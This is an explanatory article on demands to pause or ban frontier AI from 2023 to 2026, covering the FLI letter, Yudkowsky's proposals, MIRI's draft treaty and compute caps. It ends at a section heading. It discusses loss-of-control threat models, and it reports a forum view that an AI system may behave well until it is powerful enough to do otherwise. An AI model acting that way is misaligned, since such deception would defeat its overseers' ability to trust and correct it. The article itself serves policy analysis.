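# Demands to stop frontier AI: what they would halt and when they would lift

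## What a demand to stop AI must specify

Since March 2023, a growing number of people have called for some part of artificial intelligence (AI) development to stop. Computer scientists and campaigners were the first, followed by members of the US Congress and, more hesitantly, the heads of companies that build AI. Many of them fear that developers will produce a system nobody can control, and some expect such a system to kill everyone. Others worry more about jobs, propaganda or the concentration of economic power. A stop demand is any public call to stop some part of AI development, temporarily or permanently.

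Demands to stop AI differ more than the fears behind them. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank working in the US and Europe, asked every AI laboratory in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Within days Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been warning about AI for some twenty years, replied in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that this was far too little.

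Most such demands concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, so what counts as frontier changes over time. *Large-Scale AI Models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top five by training computation when it was released. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single site could repeat a training run of GPT-4's size more than twenty times in a month.

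Some people want to stop only superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses close to this wording, though the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), has "most" instead of "essentially all". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, usually defined as roughly matching the best humans at almost any task.

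### The life of a model

Suppose a company wants to build its next large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights. During pre-training, engineers feed it an enormous amount of text and have it predict each next fragment of a word, while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that later predictions improve slightly. This occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The company can halt pre-training by not starting the run or by stopping it partway. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the start of pre-training for the company's next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. A halt at this stage holds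 back the next generation of models but does not affect existing ones.

A freshly pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Engineers turn it into a good one through post-training. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better attempts at tasks. Post-training can start from any finished model, so a ban on new pre-training runs alone would let a company keep improving its existing models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, anticipated this when it drafted a treaty in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists one limit for training in general and a lower one for post-training.

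Then the company's own staff start using the model, sometimes long before the public does, to write code and run experiments, including experiments towards its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers moved from pasting in snippets of chatbot code to handing whole files to coding agents. It warns that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk of people losing control. A halt at this stage would bar staff from using a new model for that work. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Amodei has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

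The next stage is release, and the word "deployment" covers both release to the public and use inside the company. A company can offer the model as a service and keep the weights private, which lets it withdraw the model later, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. OpenAI stopped at this stage on 28 September 2026, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Customers do not get a model held back in this way, but the model still exists, and the company's staff can keep using it unless the company restricts internal use as well.

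Inference is running a trained model to get outputs, whether for staff, customers or testers. A model will often do better if it spends longer on a problem or if a thousand copies share the work, which engineers call inference scaling, so capability can rise without any training. Stopping inference means switching chips off or limiting how many a model may use. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the pause proposed in the March 2023 letter would not affect systems already on the market. Yudkowsky wanted to shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do this work, which would have ended much inference as well as training. OpenAI's own pause in September 2026 fell somewhere between these proposals. It covered training and evaluation, which means testing a model by running it, but only for the company's most capable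 models, as Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reported.

A stop can also cover work that makes AI stronger but isn't tied to any single model. This includes algorithmic research, which finds ways to get more capability from the same computation, and chip design, which makes computation cheaper.

### Counting a training run

Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A FLOP is one calculation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. A chip doing a thousand trillion operations per second would need more than 600 years to finish them, so companies use thousands of chips at once. Each step up in the exponent multiplies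 the total by ten, so a 10^26 run is five times the size of GPT-4's.

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a rule applies. It is attractive because a developer can work out a run's total beforehand from the chips and days it plans to use, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. When people asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute replied that most researchers regarded total computation as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

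However, Epoch AI normally counts only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller. Outsiders also have to estimate most of the figures. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* labels the figure of 1.2 × 10^25 for the Chinese model GLM-4 "high-precision" and the figure of 5 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 "speculative".

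### Six things to settle

A demand to stop AI can be carried out only if it specifies six things: which activity must halt, what developers may and may not do, who must comply, what triggers the stop, what ends it, and who decides that it has ended. Demands often omit one or more of these, sometimes deliberately, because a vague statement attracts more signatures than a detailed proposal.

The activity can be any of the stages above, research, chip-making, or several of these together. Drawing the line is harder. The letter drew it at a named model. MIRI drew it at a number of operations, which inspectors can check, but the same number produces a more capable model every year as methods improve. Yudkowsky wanted his ceiling to fall over time for that reason. The 2025 statement draws the line at a capability, superintelligence. This comes closest to what the signatories fear, but inspectors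 would have nothing to check until someone had built it, so somebody must judge in advance which projects might produce it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, took it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* to rule out any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. That principle is workable, but it would be very difficult to apply as a regulation.

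A demand to stop AI must specify who has to obey it. Anthropic's delay bound only Anthropic. *Stop!* (2026), by the investor Geoff Ralston, addressed everyone building frontier AI, but it was a plea and bound nobody. Yudkowsky wanted no exceptions, even for governments or militaries. The choice matters because a developer that stops alone falls behind its competitors. Amodei called even a six-week delay substantial, on the grounds that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Future of Life Institute believed in 2023 that the laboratories would like to pause and that a joint public commitment would ease the pressure on them. Such a commitment is worth little unless each party can verify that the others are keeping it.

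A stop may begin at once or wait for an event or finding that triggers it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argued against waiting for another "warning shot". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) preferred a trigger. The law would block a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety, and work would continue until then.

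A stop may end on a set date or on a lifting condition, meaning something that must be true before work resumes. A condition needs a judge, because honest people will disagree about whether developers have met it. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the judge is a council of member states that acts by unanimity. The 2025 statement sets two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, but names no judge. Anthropic judges its own delay, which it says it will extend if it is not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

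### Pause, moratorium, prohibition, shutdown, abolition

Campaigners and journalists use these words almost interchangeably. What separates them is mostly how the stop ends.

A pause is meant to end, either on a set date or when a condition is met. The Future of Life Institute offered the Asilomar conference of 1975 as a model. Scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The conference prohibited some experiments and drew up rules for the rest, and the research went ahead. The precedents in the letter's footnote fit this model less well, since they include human cloning and eugenics, and hardly anybody wants eugenics to resume, even with safety protocols.

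A moratorium is a suspension, usually imposed by an authority, and the word does not imply a particular length. The March 2023 letter called on governments to impose one if the laboratories would not pause quickly on their own. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that the moratorium must be "indefinite and worldwide".

A prohibition may or may not include conditions for lifting it. The 2025 statement does, and this confused its readers from the first day. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) has "ban" in the headline and "until" in the first sentence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said in the institute's press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

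An indefinite shutdown has no end date and no stated test for ending it. It differs from abolition, the position that nobody should ever build the technology. Yudkowsky, who called for an indefinite shutdown, thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more. That implies the work might one day be done, but he did not say how anyone would know when it was.

The policy analyst Dean Ball objected more to a ban on superintelligence "until proven safe" than to a permanent one. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced, Ball wrote that he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never exist, but he could not see how existing research would proceed under an "until proven safe" rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the clause was meant to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted, perhaps rightly,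 that Ball would really have stayed silent. Ball's worry is still a serious one, because a condition that researchers can meet only by doing the forbidden research works as a permanent ban.

The same person can demand a temporary halt to one thing and a permanent ban on another. Senator Bernie Sanders asked for a pause in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), and he also has a bill with Representative Greg Casar that, according to Common Dreams, would permanently outlaw superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari asked for both a pause and a permanent ban in one sentence, which Common Dreams quoted in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

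### The principal demands, March 2023 to December 2026

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 ranked extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but contained no request to stop anything. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have asked for a slower pace or limits. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but both would hold some models back until safety measures caught up. The activist group PauseAI has a standing demand for a pause until developers can prove their systems safe.

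- 22 March 2023, Future of Life Institute: pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky: shut down all large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely.
- 22 October 2025, Future of Life Institute: prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.
- November 2025, MIRI: adopt a treaty, led by the US and China, that bars superintelligence and caps training.
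- 3 September 2026, Sanders: pause AI development now.
- 12 September 2026, Amodei, in a call that Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reported: slow the development of powerful AI.
- 23 September 2026, Miotti: have governments prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another incident.
- 18 November 2026, Ralston: stop building AI that improves itself until there is clear evidence of safety.
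- November 2026, Ansari, as Common Dreams reported: pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.
- By 30 November 2026, Sanders and Casar, as Common Dreams reported: outlaw superintelligence permanently.
- 30 November 2026, Amodei: block by law any model that passes set capability levels without matching safety measures.
- Early December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, as Republic World reported: limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety improves.

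## Six months or indefinitely: the two demands of March 2023

The first two demands on that list are dated a week apart, but most people heard of both at about the same time. The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, and somebody posted it on social media while it was still under embargo. False names got onto the list of signatories. The press took up the letter on 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported it for Fortune in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. TIME published Yudkowsky's reply the same day.

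### What the letter asked for

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several non-profits and two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign.

The Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released earlier that month. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". It did not name these actors, though it later spoke of "a very small pool". If the laboratories failed to act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but it did not say which governments, how long they should wait first, or how long the moratorium should last.

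Nobody could have made the pause "verifiable" at the time, because an outsider would have needed to know who was running large training jobs and where. The institute listed a way to track large pools of computing power among the things that developers and policymakers should build during the pause. At least at the start, then, the laboratories would have had to trust one another to comply.

On 31 March the Future of Life Institute published an FAQ that narrowed the request. The pause would not apply to existing products or to other AI research and development, so OpenAI could go on selling GPT-4 and its competitors could go on training models up to GPT-4's level. The FAQ also changed the letter's "more powerful than GPT-4" to "larger than GPT-4" and its "at least 6 months" to "6 months". A smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one, so "more powerful" and "larger" would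 cover different systems. Neither wording gave competitors a threshold they could measure, because OpenAI had left the details of GPT-4 out of its technical report, an omission Akhil (2023) complained about in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*.

### What the time was for

The institute wanted the laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing and implementing shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts. Any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal trials, where it sets about the highest standard of proof. The footnote cites a weaker standard as precedent, the OECD's principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A car meets the OECD's standard because most people accept the risk of driving as reasonable, but hardly anyone would call a car safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A company and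 an auditor could have argued for a long time about the difference between the two standards.

Research would continue during the pause, but the institute wanted it to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and "loyal" instead of building bigger ones. It also wanted developers to help policymakers speed up several reforms: regulators dedicated to AI, watermarks to distinguish real material from synthetic, audits and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would cause.

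### No test for starting again

"At least six months" sets a minimum. The institute did not say what should happen on the first day of the seventh month.

Two sentences in the letter come close to stating a condition for lifting the pause. One sets the standard for the protocols, but the institute never wrote that training must wait until the protocols were finished, and it appointed nobody to certify them. The other gives a general principle that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. Read strictly, this principle would turn the six-month pause into one of unknown length. But the institute offered it as a reason for pausing and did not connect it to the end of the pause.

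The FAQ includes the question "What do you expect in 6 months?" The institute said it hoped that companies racing one another would use the pause to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It conceded that the governance reforms "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" but said the pause could help channel political will towards them.

In the newsletter of the same date, however, Akhil wrote that governance responses of this kind should be in place before laboratories trained even larger models. If those reforms take longer than six months, the pause must too. The institute never drew that conclusion. It had a reason to keep the pause short, because critics worried that a pause would let other countries catch up, and the institute replied that six months "is not long enough" for that. But six months was also too short for most of the work the institute wanted from the pause.

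### Why Yudkowsky did not sign

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed the letter. He did not sign it because he thought the institute had understated the danger and asked for too little.

The institute had written about AI that was becoming "human-competitive", and worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. Yudkowsky was concerned with what happens once AI is smarter than people. He expected that building such a system with anything like the methods of 2023 would kill everyone on Earth, and he considered this the obvious outcome. He also thought that nobody could calculate the critical thresholds beforehand, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. If he was right, setting the limit at GPT-4 was a guess.

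Yudkowsky estimated that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, a figure he reached by halving the sixty-odd years the field had taken to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to GPT-4. He argued that engineers could not learn from their failures here as they usually do, because a failure with a superhuman system would leave nobody alive to learn from it. OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do the safety research did not reassure him, and he said DeepMind had no plan at all. He would have backed a six-month moratorium if it had been part of a plan under which humanity survived, but he knew of no such plan.

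The case for a long halt to training depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what they need from systems too weak to kill anyone. If they can, a halt cuts off their evidence. Readers argued about this in the comments on Yudkowsky's article on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that GPT-4 was, by OpenAI's account, better aligned than GPT-3, meaning that it more reliably did what people wanted, so safety seemed to be improving along with capability. Another replied that a system may behave well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. GPT-4's good behaviour cannot settle the dispute, since both sides expected it, but Yudkowsky's case depends on something like the second view.

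### What the TIME article would have governments do

Yudkowsky sets out his provisions in a few dense paragraphs, and their details have received less attention than the slogan "shut it all down." He begins with an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, but does not define "large."

He would not exempt governments or militaries because, if the United States goes first, China has to see that the Americans are not after an advantage. The one exception he considers, if he had complete freedom to write the law, is that he might allow AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, and not on internet text, as long as it did not reach the level where it starts talking or planning. He would drop the idea at once if it complicated matters even slightly.

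He next calls for shutting down the large GPU clusters. This part of his demand goes furthest beyond the letter, because it would also cut customers off from finished models, which the institute had promised not to disturb.

His falling ceiling on training compute implies that some training below it would stay legal. "Shut it all down" therefore slightly overstates his proposal, but he gives no figure for the ceiling, so nobody can tell how much training would still be allowed.

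To stop the banned work from moving abroad, Yudkowsky wanted immediate agreements between countries and the tracking of every GPU sold. His last provision, on the use of force, drew the most attention. He wrote that if intelligence agencies find that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should be willing to destroy the data centre by airstrike. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to say openly that they will run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

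Some readers took this as a call for violence or even for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky answered in two addenda, on 30 and 31 March. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, that it is more honest to admit a policy's downsides than to hide them, and that he had in mind the lawful force that stands behind any treaty. He meant that governments should carry out a conventional strike even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation, not that they should use nuclear weapons first. He argued that they should announce this well in advance, because unclear threats had helped to start both world wars.

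Yudkowsky accepted one criticism, that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. He called his proposal "extraordinary" and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. That precedent is weaker than he needs because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and he wanted governments to be ready to strike a country that had them. He did not expect anyone to adopt the policy.

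This use of force follows from his premises. A government that believes a foreign data centre will kill its whole population has every reason to bomb it, but one that puts the risk at a few per cent has to weigh that risk against the risk of nuclear war. Very few governments in 2023 held the first belief, and the article contains no alternative proposal for those that held the second, apart from the remark that a six-month pause would be better than nothing.

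### A date against no date

A pause with a fixed end date doesn't require anyone to judge when it should end, and a company can estimate what it will lose before agreeing. But if the safety protocols are not ready after six months, training resumes without them unless the parties agree to an extension, which they would have to negotiate just when laboratories are most eager to start. Because the institute exempted other research, a laboratory could also spend the six months improving its algorithms and data, then begin its next run from a stronger position. The institute asked researchers to turn to safety and reliability, but it proposed no way of checking whether they had.

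Nobody can wait out an indefinite moratorium in this way, and it may have to hold for decades while chips and algorithms improve and a dangerous system becomes cheaper to build. Yudkowsky's falling ceiling on training compute was meant to offset this, but each cut would bring more people under the ban. With no stated test for lifting the moratorium, a government that believes it has solved the safety problem can't prove it and get permission to resume. It can either keep waiting or break the agreement.

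One LessWrong reader asked whether a smaller step that the world will take isn't better than a larger one that it never takes, particularly if the first makes the second easier. Yudkowsky had already granted that the letter was an improvement on the margin, but he objected to telling frightened people that a six-month moratorium would fix things.

### The six months that followed

No laboratory had joined the pause by 22 September 2023, when the institute counted its six months as over. The physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, whose executives he saw as stuck in a "race to the bottom". Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, said at a conference in France in June that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to the pause and had only wanted to put his view on record (Fortune, 2023). A month later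 he launched his own AI company, xAI, according to another Fortune report.

Albergotti (2023) observed in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that AI adoption had meanwhile sped up. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) gave examples of companies ignoring the letter. Meta had released a string of AI models and features and was reportedly preparing a model about as capable as OpenAI's best. OpenAI had enabled its chatbot to process audio and images.

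Yet the letter's terms allowed most of this. The institute had asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a Meta model that matched GPT-4 would not have breached it. New features for an existing product probably would not have either, unless they made the model more powerful than GPT-4 was in March. Such cases would have been hard to judge because the institute never said whether further training of GPT-4 itself counted.

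The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, wrote in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that, on a careful reading, it would have paused essentially only the training of GPT-5, which did seem to be on pause. Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, a period that would end after the institute's proposed pause. Altman gave no reason, but Marcus guessed that early tests had persuaded OpenAI to wait.

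So OpenAI, the leading company, may have done roughly what the letter asked without agreeing to it. This suggests that a halt to training alone would have achieved little. OpenAI had made no commitment to other companies, outsiders had only Altman's word, and nobody was writing the shared protocols that the pause was meant to produce.

Politics changed more than the companies did. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cited a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls in which Americans favoured a slowdown. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Marcus was less impressed and noted that no new laws had passed. The institute's executive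 director, Anthony Aguirre, wanted leaders to have the technical and legal power to halt development when it became dangerous, and said that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now".

On the anniversary, the institute recommended that owners of large amounts of computing power register it, that auditors examine powerful systems, and that companies prove their systems safe to get a licence before deployment. It did not ask for another six-month pause. The licence would include the test that the letter lacked, but it would apply to systems that companies had already trained.

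### What Yudkowsky and MIRI said about ending a ban by 2025

Yudkowsky used to argue against people who thought policy would solve the problem. He told them to first try something easier, getting a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous. When a LessWrong reader brought this up, he answered that he was still not very optimistic about policy and that "there is just nothing else left".

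By 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, had written a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a chapter called "Shut It Down". In *Resources for Chapter 13* on the book's website, they call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time" and describe the time gained as finite.

The proposed ban has grown wider since 2023. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that since nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, preventing superintelligence for decades essentially means stopping AI research and development entirely. It would make it illegal to publish certain research or run certain experiments. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* suggests, as a rough figure, that nobody should own more than eight unmonitored H100s, a type of chip for AI data centres that costs around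 $30,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the question that the TIME article left open. Their reply in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* is "No", partly because they doubt a permanent ban is possible. They expect that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that somebody would get round the ban. They also think a permanent ban would be wrong. Keeping humanity at its present level for good would probably take draconian control over what people think and do, and they want their descendants to be free to explore the stars. For these reasons, they think the ban needs what they call an off-ramp.

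As a way out of a halt, they favour making people more intelligent through biotechnology. They think the problem of aligning a superintelligence is solvable, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right. *Why would making humans smarter help?* compares such researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. They think handing the problem to an AI wouldn't help, because an AI clever enough to solve it would also be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might learn to notice their own rationalising, until they expected to succeed only when they would. They would also start with ordinary human motives.

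The plan to make people more intelligent needs a ban that holds for years or decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it cannot run alongside a race to build AI. They are not certain it would work, they want humanity to explore other routes too, and they admit that a group of engineered geniuses might try to seize power. tsvibt, who supports the idea, offers a quick argument for it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one. The argument is weaker if people can evade the ban, because cleverer people could also find cheaper ways to build the forbidden systems.

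Yudkowsky and Soares explain how their off-ramp might make people able to build superintelligence safely, but not how a government would know that it had. In effect they rely on better judges instead of a test, and somebody would still have to decide whether to trust those judges. A track record might help. One of their examples is a researcher who never expects an engineering project to finish on time and under budget unless it will, and outsiders could check the researcher's predictions on ordinary projects long before the researcher was allowed to work on AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't propose a track record as a condition.

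MIRI does not want the ban to be permanent either. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that building a superintelligence one day would be great if people could steer it to good ends. MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence until "proper mitigation efforts" exist, potentially for decades.

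The draft treaty on the book's website is harder to leave. Under *Article XV*, it has unlimited duration and no test for ending the ban, although according to a footnote, states sometimes replace a permanent treaty with a new one, as they did with the 1947 trade agreement GATT. A country may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After it withdraws, the remaining members may still act against it if they find credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

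## Limits on training compute

Like most detailed plans for stopping AI, MIRI's draft treaty sets its main limit on training compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers wrote that they would rather limit what a trained system can do, but chose compute because a government can set a limit on it before a training run starts.

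Large training runs are also hard to hide. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the option of a halt, states that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100s. Training is the last stage at which governments can enforce a stop fairly easily, because anybody with a copy of a dangerous model can run it on a machine that no inspector would notice, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

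A numerical limit is also less open to dispute than a phrase like "more powerful than GPT-4". MIRI cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

### Where the proposals draw the line

The Future of Life Institute's letter called for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". If "more powerful" means trained with more compute, the limit was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimated amount used to train GPT-4.

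Eight months after the letter, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a much lower limit. States would prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The ban would cover the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of such systems, by both civilians and armed forces. OpenAI could therefore not lawfully have kept GPT-4 under the treaty, though it could have under the letter.

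Miotti added a second threshold at 10^21 FLOP. Developers between the two thresholds would have to show that they followed safeguards such as information security, outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. His proposal would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence outright, however little compute they took. An international agency would adjust both thresholds, and could lift the upper one if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. But the states signing the treaty would promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating that agency.

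PauseAI (2024) kept the letter's phrase and tried to define it. A general AI system counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it passes any one of three tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, another name for weights
- its training took more than 10^25 FLOP
- its developers or regulators would expect it to be more capable than GPT-4

PauseAI does not say whose expectation counts in the third test, though it does want an international agency to approve large training runs. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4 itself would count as "more powerful than GPT-4" under the second test. A competitor using the same methods just to match GPT-4 would first have to guarantee its model's safety. PauseAI may have adopted a number already in use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which has a co-author from PauseAI, mentions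 10^25 as a figure that regulatory proposals often use as an initial ceiling, above which a model gets closer scrutiny.

MIRI's draft of November 2025 returns to Miotti's limit of 10^24 FLOP and prohibits any training run above it. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run beforehand and open all its code and data to the treaty's technical body. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can pause the run if it sees worrying behaviour. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. The draft sets a separate, lower cap for post-training. It also allows the technical body to exempt safe projects, such as self-driving cars, even from the 10^24 limit.

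The technical body may also test models from the monitored band to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces and whether the limits need to change.

The two treaties use the same number but count FLOP differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which leaves unclear how to count the less precise 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that developers also use. MIRI counts the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching formats.

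### Which models would have crossed it

The table compares published estimates of training compute for six models with three thresholds. The 10^24 threshold comes from Miotti and MIRI, the 10^25 from PauseAI, and the last from reading the letter as a limit on size. MIRI uses the first three estimates, and the other three are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? | Above GPT-4? |
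|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 × 10^25 (speculative) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of these conclusions would hold even if the compute estimates were far off. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 would have to be five times too high for the model to fall below PauseAI's limit. GLM-4 is less certain because its estimate exceeds the limit by only a fifth. Under a treaty, inspectors could check the developer's records, which would remove most of the uncertainty.

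According to MIRI's researchers, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. About 30 had passed 10^25, of which GPT-4 was the first, according to MIRI's summary of the draft. MIRI deliberately set its cap well below what companies already do, because its researchers do not know what size of run would produce a dangerous model and prefer to err on the low side. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships to meet its limits. MIRI doesn't ask anyone to scrap a model, however, partly because the weights of many are already public and cannot be recalled.

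### How a fixed cap loosens

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models every year because researchers find better algorithms and prepare better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, which took the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Researchers describe the gain using effective compute, the number of operations a training run uses multiplied by the improvement in efficiency since some reference date.

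Take GPT-4 as the reference and suppose that efficiency triples every year. GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times a cap of 10^24. After one year, a run at the cap is worth 3 × 10^24 FLOP in GPT-4's terms. After two years it is worth 9 × 10^24, and after three it is worth 2.7 × 10^25, which is more than GPT-4 had. The run draws level when 3^t = 20, so

t = log 20 / log 3 ≈ 2.7 years.

If efficiency improves sixfold every year, the answer is log 20 / log 6, or about 1.7 years.

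Algorithmic gains since GPT-4 loosen a compute cap even if they come before a treaty is signed. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so at the slower of these rates a training run of 10^24 operations would have matched it around the end of 2025, just after MIRI published its draft. Miotti and MIRI both propose a cap of 10^24, but MIRI's came two years later, which makes it nine times looser if efficiency tripled each year and thirty-six times looser if it grew sixfold. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that models at the cap will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time any agreement takes effect. They chose 10^24 partly to leave room for this, since they did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025.

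There is some direct evidence that the link between training compute and capability is loosening. DeepSeek-V3 used about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute, and MIRI still counted it near the state of the art in August 2025.

### How fast is the loosening?

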